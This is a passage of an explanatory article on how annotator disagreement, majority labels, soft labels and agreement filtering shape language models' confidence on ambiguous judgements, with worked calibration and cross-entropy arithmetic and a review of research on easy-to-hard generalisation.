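# How language models trained on labelled data handle ambiguous and context-dependent judgements

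## How a graded judgement becomes a single label

A large language model is a program that learns from examples to produce text. Developers shape much of its behaviour by labelling some of those examples with a category such as "rude", a choice between two answers, or a pass or fail. For many questions one label per example is enough, because nearly everyone would give the same one. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) contrasts one such question, "Does this image contain a bird?", with "Is this comment toxic?", on which attentive people often disagree.

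People often ask language models questions like the one about the toxic comment, such as whether an email sounds too blunt or whether a joke would hurt the person it is about. Some of these questions have no single right answer, and others would have one if the person asking had described more of the situation. Standard practice in machine learning still records one answer per example, and researchers disagree about whether this makes models handle unclear cases worse. Much of the disagreement is about what happens to an unclear judgement between when people make it and when a model learns from it.

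### From five votes to one training example

Suppose one Wikipedia editor asks another, "Did you actually read the page before you changed it?" A team that wants a model to recognise rude messages shows this one to five annotators, people who label examples for training or testing a model. Three label it "rude" and two label it "not rude". The annotator distribution, the share of annotators who choose each label for an item, is 60% "rude" and 40% "not rude".

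The most common practice, according to Plank, is to aggregate the votes, so the team would probably record "rude". This is a majority label, meaning the most common vote among the annotators. It is also a hard label, meaning a single category treated as certain. The training file omits the two dissenting votes and gives the editor's message the same label as a string of obscenities that all five annotators called rude.

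Real datasets often have fewer than five annotators per item. For *Beyond Hate* (2026), a dataset about uncivil and intolerant posts, three annotators voted after a second look at the items on which the two experts among them had disagreed. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) uses Civil Comments, a large archive of comments on news articles, and counts a comment as toxic when at least half of its raters say it is. Four raters judged 66% of the comments, and a two-two tie among them counts as toxic.

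Some teams knowingly give ambiguous items a single label. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Three believed that some of their items were ambiguous, but they needed a single label for the next step of their work. Voting also helps because individual annotators' slips and quirks tend to cancel out. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models' labels with those of three human coders and found that the models generally agreed better with the coders' majority than with individual coders. Part of the disagreement therefore looked like individual variation, which aggregation reduces.

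Five votes are still a small sample. If 60% of all the people the team might have hired would call the editor's message rude, the majority of a new panel of five would label it "rude" about 68% of the time and "not rude" the other 32%. The recorded label would depend a good deal on who was working that day.

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) traces many of the more elaborate ways of combining annotators' votes to a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. The method assumes that each item has one hidden true label, estimates how often each annotator errs, and then finds the label that best explains the votes. Two reliable annotators can therefore outweigh three careless ones. This improves on a majority vote when a true label exists, but it treats every disagreement as annotator error, even when the message itself is ambiguous.

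A team can also keep the proportions by using soft labels, which are training targets that preserve the annotator distribution. The editor's message would enter the data as 0.6 "rude" and 0.4 "not rude", and training would push the model towards those shares instead of towards full confidence in "rude". The team has to pay for several votes on every item, and the 0.6 is only an estimate, since five votes can only give shares in steps of 20%. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, describe a less studied kind of label that records a range of plausible shares. Such a label could distinguish three votes out of five from three hundred out of five hundred, whereas an ordinary soft label would be 0.6 for both.

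The team can also discard the message. Agreement filtering removes items that annotators labelled differently before training or testing, and its strictness varies. *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?* (2025) removed an item only when all three annotators had given different labels, and the researchers settled two-to-one splits themselves by going back to the text. The editor's message would be kept under that rule but removed under one that required unanimity.

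Research on politeness supplies a close real parallel to the editor's message. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013), in *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, collected over 10,000 requests that users of Wikipedia and of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange had made of one another. Five annotators rated each request on a slider from "very impolite" to "very polite", and the researchers adjusted for each person's use of the scale, averaged the five scores and sorted the requests into quarters. Then they checked how often all five annotators had come down on the same side of the line between polite and impolite:

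| Quarter of requests, by average score | Wikipedia: all five agree | Stack Exchange: all five agree |
|---|---|---|
| Least polite | 62% | 37% |
| Second | 8% | 4% |
| Third | 3% | 6% |
| Most polite | 51% | 46% |

Some of this pattern is to be expected, because a request with an average score near the middle will usually have scores on both sides of it. Still, unanimous agreement in the two middle quarters is hardly more common than it would be among five coin tosses, which all match about 6% of the time. The researchers concluded that "polite" and "impolite" were not reliable categories there, so they defined the two classes as the top and bottom quarters and left the middle half out of the classification task.

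Their best classifier reached 83.8% accuracy on the Wikipedia requests, against 86.7% for a new set of human raters. Both figures cover only the half of the data with clear ratings. Nine years later, *TyDiP* (2022) repeated the procedure in nine languages, with 500 requests in each, and again kept only the top and bottom quarters for its test set. A model could do badly on borderline requests without lowering its score on such a test.

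### Why annotators give different labels

Nobody can tell from a three-two vote why the annotators disagreed. Researchers have drawn up several overlapping lists of causes, and five causes matter for what follows.

Sometimes the wording is ambiguous. Plank gives the example of a person who is asked whether everything is ok and answers "I'm just mad at my agent". Annotators have to label the answer as a yes or a no, though it could be read as either.

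Sometimes the wording is clear but the context is missing. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, give the example of "Keep the hell out", which looks hostile unless the reader knows that the previous post asked for the title of "that 'hell out' movie". They took 10,000 posts from Civil Comments, whose original raters had seen each post alone, and had new annotators rate them with the previous post in view. For one post, which called its recipient "such a tattle tale", 36.6% of raters found it toxic without context and 80% did with context, so the majority label changed from non-toxic to toxic.

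Across the whole set, the share of "toxic" votes changed for 33.9% of posts, usually downwards, while 94.7% of posts kept the same yes-or-no label. Different people rated the two versions, so some of the change is due to chance. But the two percentages also show that a yes-or-no label can hide a considerable shift in opinion when the majority stays the same. Annotators who lack context tend to invent it. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) lists differences in inferred context as a separate cause of disagreement, and the five people who judged the editor's message may each have imagined a different history between the two editors. The politeness researchers tried to prevent this by telling every annotator to imagine an email from a co-worker.

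Annotators can also disagree because a label is vaguely defined, even when they all understand the text. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Berlin decided", where the city's name stands for a government. Annotators told to mark names as places or as organisations could defend either choice, and a line in the instructions would settle it. Harvey and colleagues separate such cases from items that contain too little information, because better instructions help only with vague labels.

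People who agree on all of that can still disagree because their values differ. Two annotators may read a joke about a priest in the same way and apply the same definition of "offensive", yet disagree about whether mocking religion does harm. More context will not resolve this disagreement. Xu and Jurgens report research in which annotators' moral values influenced their judgements of offensiveness more than their geographic or cultural background did.

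Some labels are plain errors. Harvey and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a tree labelled as a strawberry, which is wrong even if nobody knows the species of the tree. Tired annotators make mistakes, and some annotators skim for keywords. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that annotators give inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. That figure is not an error rate, since a person's answers may also vary when a message really is borderline.

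The share of disagreement caused by annotator error varies widely between datasets. *Different Tastes of Entities* (2024) examined three datasets in which annotators had labelled names as people, places or organisations, and attributed 10.5%, 41.5% and 67.2% of the disagreements to annotator error. Whether a disagreement counted as an error also depended on the guidelines. When the supermarket chain Edeka appeared as somewhere to go, a disagreement over "place" or "organisation" counted as a mistake under the guidelines for the Bavarian data, whereas in English the researchers would have attributed it to a change of guidelines. Misdiagnosing disagreement can also harm annotators. Harvey and colleagues describe a study in which managers treated all low-agreement work as error and refused to pay many annotators, though the tasks themselves may have been unclear.

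### Grey-area cases and hard cases

A grey-area case is an item on which careful people disagree, or which nobody can settle without more context, whereas a hard case has a right answer that is difficult to find. For example, five people without a calculator might well vote three to two that 1,763 is a prime number. The majority would be wrong, because 1,763 is 41 times 43. The votes would be split exactly as they were for the editor's message, but an expert could correct only the label on the number.

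Researchers who have only the votes must guess whether an item is ambiguous or just hard. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) had three annotators make 2,100 scoring decisions in an educational assessment. They were unanimous on 1,887 and split two to one on 213, and the paper treats a split as a sign of genuine ambiguity. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) interprets the disagreement in its own data differently. It clustered around conceptually demanding questions on which people's knowledge varied with their education, and these look more like hard cases.

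Unanimous agreement does not prove that an item is clear-cut either. If opinion in the wider population divides 60 to 40, three annotators will all agree by chance 28% of the time. The educational study also recorded how long its annotators took, which gives a second indication because people can find an item difficult and still choose the same answer. Agreement and time taken were correlated but not interchangeable.

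Ideally, a model finds the answer to a hard case, and expressing doubt is second best. In a grey-area case, though, the best available answer may be to report that judgements are split or to ask for the missing context.

### Where labels enter a language model

The largest part of a language model's training uses no labels of this kind. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a vast quantity of ordinary text. The target is the token that actually comes next, so nobody has to judge whether a message in the text is rude. This produces a base model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that developers filter the text beforehand to reduce harmful content, so human judgement has some effect on what the model learns from. But if the text contains a quarrel in which one writer calls a message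 rude and another defends it, the model learns to continue either side.

Labels enter during post-training, when training on demonstrations, preferences and rewards turns a base model into an assistant. Post-training often starts with supervised fine-tuning. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes this step as training on pairs of a prompt and a response, still by predicting the next token. The response serves as the label. If the prompt asks whether the editor's message is rude, the response might be "Yes", or it might explain that some readers would hear an accusation in the message. Either response is a single target, but the longer one includes the disagreement. What a model learns about ambiguous cases at this stage therefore depends partly on what its developers tell the people who write the demonstrations.

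Next come preferences. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. A standard formula links the scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores correspond to an even split among annotators, and a score difference of about 0.4 corresponds to 60% of them preferring A. But when developers collect a single vote on each pair, the data record only that A won. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that pairwise comparisons may hide how strong a preference is.

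Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then trains the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself. Some developers skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, a method called direct preference optimization. These pairs need not come from people. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 pairs used to train OLMo 3, a family of open models, in which a large model wrote every chosen answer and a much smaller one wrote every rejected answer. Because no annotators voted on those pairs, there was no distribution of votes to preserve.

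Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned judge with an automatic check, such as a unit test or an exact match with a stored answer (Verma, 2026, *What Broke & Why*). Developers use it mainly for mathematics, programming and other tasks where a program can check whether an answer is right. The editor's message fits this format only if somebody first converts the three-two vote into the stored answer "rude".

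### Confidence, calibration and a worked example

A model's confidence can be stated in its output or implicit in the probability it assigns to an answer. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the model is right. For example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain.

Take a model that makes ten predictions, each with 80% confidence, and gets six of them right. Its accuracy is 60%, so it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Expected calibration error (ECE) extends the same comparison to a mixed set of predictions. One sorts the predictions into groups of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, ignores whether the gap is positive or negative, and averages the gaps with larger groups counting for more:

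ECE = sum over groups of (n / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here n is the number of predictions in a group and N is the total. For the ten predictions alone, ECE is |0.6 − 0.8| = 0.20. If ten more predictions are made with 60% confidence and six of those are also right, the second group has no gap. ECE over all twenty then falls to (10/20 × 0.20) + (10/20 × 0) = 0.10, although the model is just as overconfident on the first ten. A model can therefore have a low average error and still be poorly calibrated on a minority of items, and grey-area cases may well be a minority. The calculation also requires an answer key, which for the editor's message is only the majority of five votes.

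### The question and three views of it

There are three views on whether training on clear-cut labels makes language models weaker on ambiguous cases. The first is that single labels teach false certainty because collapsing repeated judgements into a majority label can discard meaningful structure, a point *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) makes in summarising a growing literature. The second is that clear cases are enough, since a model that has learned a category from plain examples can recognise that an unclear item lies near the boundary. The third is that the training objective removes uncertainty whatever the labels are like, because post-training rewards a model for committing to one answer.

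## The view that single labels teach false certainty

People who hold this view think that reducing five votes to one label discards information the model needs. Researchers first made this argument about datasets for narrow tasks, such as tagging words and classifying sentences, and have since extended it to the preference data used to train assistants.

### From noise to signal

Aroyo and Welty (2015) made an early and still-cited version of this case in *Truth Is a Lie*. They had asked annotators which relation a medical sentence expressed between two highlighted terms. One sentence reported signs of nephrogenic systemic fibrosis in patients who had received gadolinium agents. Some annotators chose "cause" and others chose "side effect", and medical experts could not tell from the sentence which was right. The annotators all agreed on another sentence, which called antibiotics the first-line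 treatment for typhus. They split over a third, which said that a wartime shortage of antibiotics led people to use DDT against the insects that carry typhus. The split reflected the sentence's wording, which only hints that antibiotics treat the disease.

Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement between annotators gives information about the sentence, whereas most teams treated it as noise. They also doubted that longer instructions were the right response. In one sentence, Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital". Under the guidelines of a 2002 annotation project, annotators had to label her as located in the capital, though the natural reading is that she had left. Such a rule produces agreement by making annotators give an answer they may not believe. Aroyo and Welty also claim that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative, but the case against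 single labels requires only that some items have more than one defensible answer.

*Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a conversation about moving freight. One speaker asks the other to hook an engine to a boxcar and "send it to Corning". "It" could mean the engine or the boxcar, and the speakers carry on without settling which. The boxcar becomes the likelier reading only when they start discussing a load of oranges. An annotator who has to pick one before then must record a distinction that the speakers had not needed to make.

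*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) named the movement data perspectivism and described two versions of it. In the weak version, a team consults many annotators but still reduces their answers to one label. In the strong version, it keeps every answer through training and testing. Basile and colleagues argued that the problem extends well beyond matters of taste. When pathologists graded slides of ovarian cancer, for instance, their agreement was only 0.25 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. They also argued for keeping minority votes on political grounds, because a model passes on the opinions of a few annotators to many users, who may take them for objective advice.

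Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for all of this, because "disagreement" suggests that only one side can be right. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* surveys the datasets and methods that researchers have since produced. But the older habit of seeking a single correct label persists. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) call it a "consensus trap" in their review of work on annotation from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025.

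Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) present the version of this view most relevant to assistants in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (*Selbstzweck* is German for "an end in itself"). They cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. Their argument is partly moral: developers should preserve the variation whether or not it improves performance, because preference data influence whose values an assistant follows. They accept that some decisions must have a single outcome. A court has to issue one ruling, for example, but it can publish the dissenting opinions alongside it. The paper reports no new experiments, and a reader could accept its moral claim without believing that single labels make models overconfident.

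### The argument in steps

The claim about overconfidence runs roughly as follows:

1. On some items, careful annotators give different answers, and the split tells us something about the item.
2. A majority label or an agreement filter removes that split from the training data.
3. Training moves a model's confidence towards the confidence in its targets.
4. The model has no other good source for the missing split.
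5. So the model will be more certain about grey-area cases than people are.

The first premise is false wherever the dissenting votes are mistakes, and how often that happens is an empirical question. People who think clear cases are enough reject the fourth premise. The third premise holds mathematically for ordinary training on labels, but it may not hold at all for later stages of post-training. For that reason, those who blame the training objective accept that confidence goes wrong but doubt that better labels would fix it.

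### Cross-entropy and the vote share

Developers usually train a classifier by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty for giving low probability to the target. Let q be the model's probability that a message is "rude", and let t be the target, the share of "rude" in the label. The penalty for one message is:

loss = −t × log(q) − (1 − t) × log(1 − q)

A hard label of "rude" sets t to 1. The second term disappears and leaves a penalty of −log(q), which is 0.51 when the model gives "rude" a probability of 0.6, 0.11 at 0.9 and 0.01 at 0.99. The penalty reaches zero only at a probability of 1, so at any lower value the model can still reduce its penalty on that message by raising that probability.

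A soft label of 0.6 has a different lowest point. The loss stops falling where its slope is zero:

−t/q + (1 − t)/(1 − q) = 0, which gives q = t

So the model minimises its loss by answering 0.6, where the loss is 0.67. If it answers 0.99, the loss rises to 1.85, and training will lower its confidence. Supervised fine-tuning of a language model applies the same kind of penalty to each token of the response.

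A model learns from many messages at once, so hard labels that are each too certain can still give the right answer when averaged.

### What the model learns from 60/40 messages

Imagine 10,000 messages like the editor's, so similar that the model cannot tell them apart and has to give them all the same probability. For each message, every annotator independently has a 60% chance of saying "rude". The team gives each message a hard label. The average loss then has the same form as before, except that t is now the fraction of the 10,000 messages with the label "rude". The model does best by answering with that fraction, which depends on how the team arrived at its labels:

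| What the team records for each message | Model learns, if 60% of annotators would say "rude" | Model learns, if 80% would | Messages kept in the 60% case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random annotator's answer | 0.60 | 0.80 | All |
| The shares from five votes, as a soft label | 0.60 | 0.80 | All |
| The majority of five votes | 0.68 | 0.94 | All |
| The majority of 25 votes | 0.85 | Over 0.99 | All |
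| The shared answer, if all five agree | 0.88 | Over 0.99 | 9% |

The 0.68 is the same 68% chance of a "rude" majority as before (0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 for three, four and five votes). For the last row, all five annotators say "rude" with probability 0.6⁵, or about 0.078, and all five say "not rude" with probability 0.4⁵, or about 0.010. The team therefore keeps about 8.8% of its messages, and 88% of those have the label "rude".

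The hard labels cause no error in the first row. Each one greatly overstates the certainty about its own message, but 40% of them are the opposite label, so the model ends up at 0.60, just as it would with soft labels. Basile and colleagues describe a simple way to use this when a team has several votes on a message, which is to copy the message once for each vote and label each copy with that vote. With three votes for "rude" and two for "not rude", the five penalties add up to exactly five times the soft-label penalty, so the total is still lowest at 0.6.

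The distortion comes from aggregation and filtering, and paying for more annotators makes it worse if the team keeps taking majorities. A panel of 25 gives a much better picture of opinion than one person does, but if the team records only the majority answer, the model learns a probability of 0.85 for the more common view. That figure approaches 1 as the panel grows. Only an exact 50/50 split is unaffected, because neither answer has a lead for the vote to exaggerate.

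This qualifies some of the complaints in the literature. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) attributes hidden ambiguity in data to using too few annotators and to enforcing consensus by majority vote. Xu and colleagues likewise object that the major public preference datasets either rely on one annotator or aggregate several. Using a single annotator per item does hide disagreement from anyone who inspects the data later, but in the worked example it leaves the average intact, whereas a majority vote changes it.

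The same arithmetic applies to reward models, because developers normally fit their scores to people's choices with cross-entropy. If 60% of annotators would prefer answer A on each of many similar pairs, training on one annotator's vote per pair gives the right score difference, about 0.4. Training on the majority vote of five annotators gives about 0.8, and the majority vote of 25 gives about 1.7. If the team keeps only the pairs on which five out of five annotators agree, the difference is about 2.0, five times too large. An assistant trained on those scores would be rewarded as if a mild preference were a strong one.

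Methods designed to respect disagreement can still make labels more certain than the votes behind them. One method that Basile and colleagues list as weakly perspectivist collects at least 12 votes per item, keeps the majority label if the majority is statistically significant, and otherwise discards the item. At the usual 5% threshold, significance takes at least ten votes out of 12. This rule would keep about 9% of the 60/40 messages, and a model trained on those would learn to give the 60% label a probability of 0.97. Aroyo and Welty kept all their votes, but they scored each relation by the cosine between the sentence's votes and a unanimous vote for that relation, and treated the score as a probability. If the votes split three to two between two relations, the leading one scores 0.83, although it received 60% of the votes.

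One limit on the worked example is that sharpening is sometimes what a team wants. Suppose that a message is plainly rude and that one vote in ten is a slip. A model trained on single votes would learn a 0.90 probability that the message is rude, while one trained on majorities of five would learn 0.99, which is closer to the truth. The same calculation distorts the labels on the editor's message because it treats slips and considered dissent alike. The case against majority labels therefore depends on whether the first premise is true.

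The other limit is that a large network that goes over the same data several times may memorise individual labels, such as "rude" for message 4,017 and "not rude" for message 4,018. It no longer has to give the two messages the same probability, so the hard labels do push it towards certainty on each one. It may then judge new messages with the same confidence, calling one rude and the next fine. Soft labels offer some protection, because the memorised target will often be a fraction.

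### When the grey areas look different

Real grey-area cases can usually be distinguished from clear ones. The editor's message contains no insult and no thanks, and a model can detect both facts. If a team filters out nearly all messages of this kind, the model trains on obscenities and polite requests, and its loss barely depends on its output for the messages in between. Training would not correct an output of 0.5 or 0.99 for these messages, so the model's output for the editor's message will depend on how it extrapolates from messages that are unlike it.

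The mathematics does not determine how confident a model will be about ambiguous messages if they were filtered out of its training data. A model that has learned to weigh signs of rudeness against signs of courtesy might detect little of either and give an answer near the middle. Another might have learned that the word "actually" appeared mostly in hostile messages and answer with full confidence. Experiments are needed to show which happens, but a team that filters out ambiguous messages gives up its most direct means of correcting the second model.

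Keeping only the examples on which all annotators agree can remove much of a dataset. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined GoEmotions, a set of about 58,000 Reddit comments, each sorted by three to five annotators into 27 emotions and a neutral category. All the annotators chose the same emotion for only 13.6% of the comments. Some disagreement is inevitable with so many categories, and a sensible team would probably use a looser rule. But requiring unanimity would also have removed nearly all the requests in the middle quarters of the politeness data, where the only two sides were polite and impolite.

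Plank objects that filtering wastes data and cites a study in which filtering also made models perform worse. She adds that many papers on learning from disagreement still score their models against hard labels. Such a score measures whether a model picks the majority's answer, but not whether it gave that answer a probability of 60% or 99%.

### Noise in the soft labels

Soft labels also have a weakness, because a small panel gives only a rough estimate of how annotators in general would judge a message. If 60% of annotators would call a message rude, a panel of five produces a soft label of exactly 0.6 only 35% of the time. It produces 0.8 or 1.0 another 34% of the time, and 0.4 or less in the remaining cases. When all five say "rude", the soft label is the same as a hard label. A sceptic can fairly ask why a model should learn to copy fractions that might differ with another panel.

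Larger panels help, but they are expensive. Aroyo and Welty found that the pattern of votes across their medical relations was still changing at ten workers per sentence and settled at about 15. Their workers had many relations to choose from, so a yes-or-no question may need fewer, though Basile and colleagues suggest at least 12 annotators for two-way questions.

The better reply is that collecting more data reduces the effect of noise but not of bias. Soft labels from panels of five are often wrong individually, but their errors tend to cancel out, so their average over 10,000 similar messages will usually fall within half a percentage point of the true value, 0.6. Majority labels for the same messages will average about 0.68, and collecting more messages will not bring that average closer to 0.6.

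This reply works only if the model has enough similar items to average over. For rare or unusual items, the usual remedy is to mix the two kinds of label. In *Beyond Black & White*, Fornaciari, Uma and colleagues train a model to predict the standard label and, as a second task, the spread of votes, so that the standard label limits the effect of noise when an item has few votes. Uma and colleagues compared methods on six datasets averaging between 2.5 and 51 votes per item. Soft labels alone worked best where there were many votes from good annotators. Elsewhere, combining soft labels with expert labels generally gave the most accurate models. However, they chose tasks that people usually regard as objective, so their comparison does not cover disagreements about values.

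A team can also ask each annotator for a soft label, which spreads probability over the categories, for example "most likely a dog, but possibly a wolf". *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals* (Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues, 2022) compared soft labels with hard labels, which name a single category, in experiments on images. The researchers assumed that with n categories, a soft label costs about n times as much as a hard one. Their analysis favours soft labels when examples are scarce and hard labels when they are plentiful. The experiments measured how well a model recovers the similarities between images, which is not the same as matching a split vote. Still, the result suggests that having many hard labels can make up for some of what a single label leaves out.

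Plank describes the balance between more items and more annotators as an open problem. The worked example gives part of an answer. A team that can pay for 15,000 votes could buy 15 on each of 1,000 messages or one on each of 15,000. If the messages are interchangeable, the model learns 0.60 equally precisely either way, and the larger set will probably include more kinds of message. But a team that trains on single votes still needs repeated votes on some messages for testing, because nobody can tell from one vote whether 60% or 90% of people would call the editor's message rude. With repeated votes, the team can find the messages that divide people and check the model's confidence on them.

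## The view that clear cases are enough to learn from

People who hold this view would leave the editor's message out of the training data, or at least not pay for many votes on it. They expect more labelling mistakes on items that annotators disagree about, whatever the reason. They also think contradictory labels on similar items waste data. Their newest argument is that a language model has already learned the concept of rudeness in pretraining, so a few clear examples are enough to show it which concept the developers want.

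### Disagreement as measurement error

The worry about mistakes is much older than language models. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) devised their method of weighting votes by reliability for use with patient records. Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the documentation for a modern software version, describes the two steps the method alternates between. One step uses the observers' error rates to estimate the probability of each possible true answer, and the other uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates.

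Suppose the method estimates that two annotators are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. The first two call the editor's message rude and the other three do not. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of "rude" are (0.9/0.1)² to (0.6/0.4)³, or about 24 to 1, and the method gives "rude" a probability of 96%. But that probability is meaningful only if the message has a true answer, and it may not have one. The method will also give a low reliability estimate to an annotator who often dissents for good reasons, which reduces the weight of that person's votes on every other message.

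Researchers still work in this tradition. Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues, in *When Annotators Disagree*, use agreement between annotators to estimate how labels go wrong, then use that estimate in training.

Random slips do fairly little harm, because common learning algorithms tolerate them well. In *Learning with Annotation Noise*, Beigman and Beigman Klebanov (2009) argued that contested items are more dangerous. In their model, all annotators agree on easy items, but each labels "hard" items, which include grey-area cases, at random and may favour one label. If many contested items have similar features, their random labels can shift the model's decision boundary and make it misclassify some easy items. They called this "hard case bias".

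The damage depends on the algorithm. For a learner that minimises its number of errors, they proved that the worst-case bias shrinks as the dataset grows. With 10,000 examples, 15% of them contested, they could not rule out that the model would misclassify about 1% of the easy items. But such a learner is impractical for large datasets. They also analysed the voted perceptron, which corrects itself after each mistake and was widely used by language researchers at the time. Under simplified assumptions, its bias could stay constant however large the dataset became. Both results assume the most harmful arrangement of contested items, so they don't show how much bias is typical.

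Their remedy was to get a second vote on each item and ignore the items in dispute during training. Two annotators would disagree about the editor's message 48% of the time, so a second vote would catch about half of such messages. The other half would stay in the data as apparently clear examples.

### What a contested label costs

*quality vs quantity in data annotation* (2007), a blog post, cites a standard result from learning theory on how many more examples a learner needs when some labels are wrong. The minimum grows in proportion to:

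1 / (1 − 2η)²

Here η is the share of wrong labels. Suppose that the majority view is the right answer and that one random annotator labels each message:

| Annotators who would give the right label | Wrong labels | Examples needed, relative to perfect labels |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 1.2 times as many |
| 80% | 20% | 2.8 times as many |
| 60% | 40% | 25 times as many |

On this measure, one vote on a message that is clear to 95% of people is worth about 20 votes on a message like the editor's, and no amount of data is enough when people are evenly split. Taking majorities does not help. The majority of five votes would be wrong on 32% of the 60/40 messages, which reduces the multiplier from 25 to 7.5, but each label then requires five votes, so the multiplier for total votes rises to 37.5.

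This is a good argument for a team that wants its model to find the more popular answer. But a team that wants its model to learn the 60/40 split needs the minority votes, which the formula counts as mistakes.

Some teams have gone further and deliberately removed contested items. For example, ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios, excludes ambiguous ones.

### Ten easy examples

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of the argument from pretraining in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. Their main model was the largest base version of Llama 2, which is now several generations old. They used four sets of questions: school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, trivia that requires combining several facts, and arithmetic word problems. They sorted the questions by six human measures of difficulty, including school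 grade, expert ratings, length and the number of reasoning steps, and by a seventh based on the performance of smaller models.

They then showed the model either easy or hard examples and tested it on hard questions. In the main experiments they simply put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. In others they used 160 examples to train a small classifier on top of the model or to adjust the model itself. Their measure compares the benefit of easy examples with the benefit of hard ones:

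gap recovered = (accuracy with easy examples − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with hard examples − accuracy with none)

For example, if a model gets 50% of the hard questions right with no examples, 60% with hard examples and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples have recovered 80% of the gap. With examples in the prompt, Hase and colleagues found recoveries between about 70% and 100%:

| Test questions | How they defined difficulty | Gap recovered | 95% margin of error |
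|---|---|---|---|
| School science | Grade | 96% | ±10 points |
| High-school and college subjects | High school or college | 97% | ±59 points |
| Trivia | Reasoning steps | 72% | ±93 points |
| Arithmetic word problems | Reasoning steps | 79% | ±60 points |

Only the result for school science is precise. The margin of error for trivia is wide enough to include no benefit. The margins are wide partly because the measure divides by a gap that can be small. Across the high-school and college questions, for instance, ten examples of mixed difficulty raised accuracy only from 48% to 57%. When the researchers tested on questions of every difficulty, the margins were narrower and the recoveries ranged from 87% to 100%. The general finding is therefore better supported than the individual figures for hard questions.

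Examples helped less when they were further below the difficulty of the test questions. On college questions, examples from eighth-grade science recovered 74% of the gap, and ten examples from third grade recovered 57%, even though they contained no college physics. Hase and colleagues concluded that the examples had drawn out knowledge the model already had, which is the argument from latent knowledge. They suggested that easy examples may lead a model to answer according to an internal representation of what is true, which would work equally well for easy and hard questions.

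Learning the format of an answer from the examples does not fully explain the model's accuracy. When the researchers checked this with trivially simple questions in the same format, accuracy still varied with the difficulty of the examples. However, they could not rule out that some test questions had appeared in the pretraining data and that the model remembered the answers.

In the same study, Hase and colleagues deliberately added errors to the labels, giving hard examples twice the error rate of easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, models trained on the easy examples did better on college questions than models trained on the hard ones. They considered the two-to-one ratio plausible because even experts make many mistakes on specialised questions. Training on easy examples also gave better results more often than not when hard ones cost twice as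 much to collect. A team with a fixed budget might therefore choose easy examples even for a model that will be used on hard questions.

### Judging answers instead of writing them

Post-training often relies on a reward model, so it also matters whether one trained on easy problems can score answers to hard ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested this on competition mathematics problems with five difficulty levels. They trained some models to write solutions and others to check each step, using only problems from levels 1 to 3, and treated levels 4 and 5 as hard.

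Training on easy problems alone slightly reduced the overall accuracy of the models that write solutions, from 31.4% to 30.0% for a smaller model and from 35.4% to 32.2% for a larger one, in the comparison that used the better training solutions. Sun and colleagues also sampled many solutions to each problem and chose the answer by a vote, weighting each solution by the score it received from a model trained to judge solutions. This was more accurate than an unweighted vote, especially on hard problems. They concluded that judging solutions transfers from easy to hard problems better than writing them does.

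Reinforcement learning with these judges gave weaker results on hard problems. In the best runs, overall accuracy rose from 28.8% to 34.0%, higher than that of an earlier system trained on all five levels. But accuracy on easy problems rose from 44.1% to 53.8%, while accuracy on hard ones rose only from 14.9% to 16.0%, or about three more problems solved. In one run that also trained on hard problems, scored only by the judge, accuracy on hard problems fell to 10.7%. The evidence that easy supervision transfers is therefore stronger for choosing among finished solutions than for training a model to write them.

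### Ten bins of difficulty

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker transfer. They note that recent studies disagree about which examples to select. Pikus and colleagues, for instance, got the best results from reinforcement learning on the hardest examples, while Ding and colleagues got theirs when training and test questions were equally difficult.

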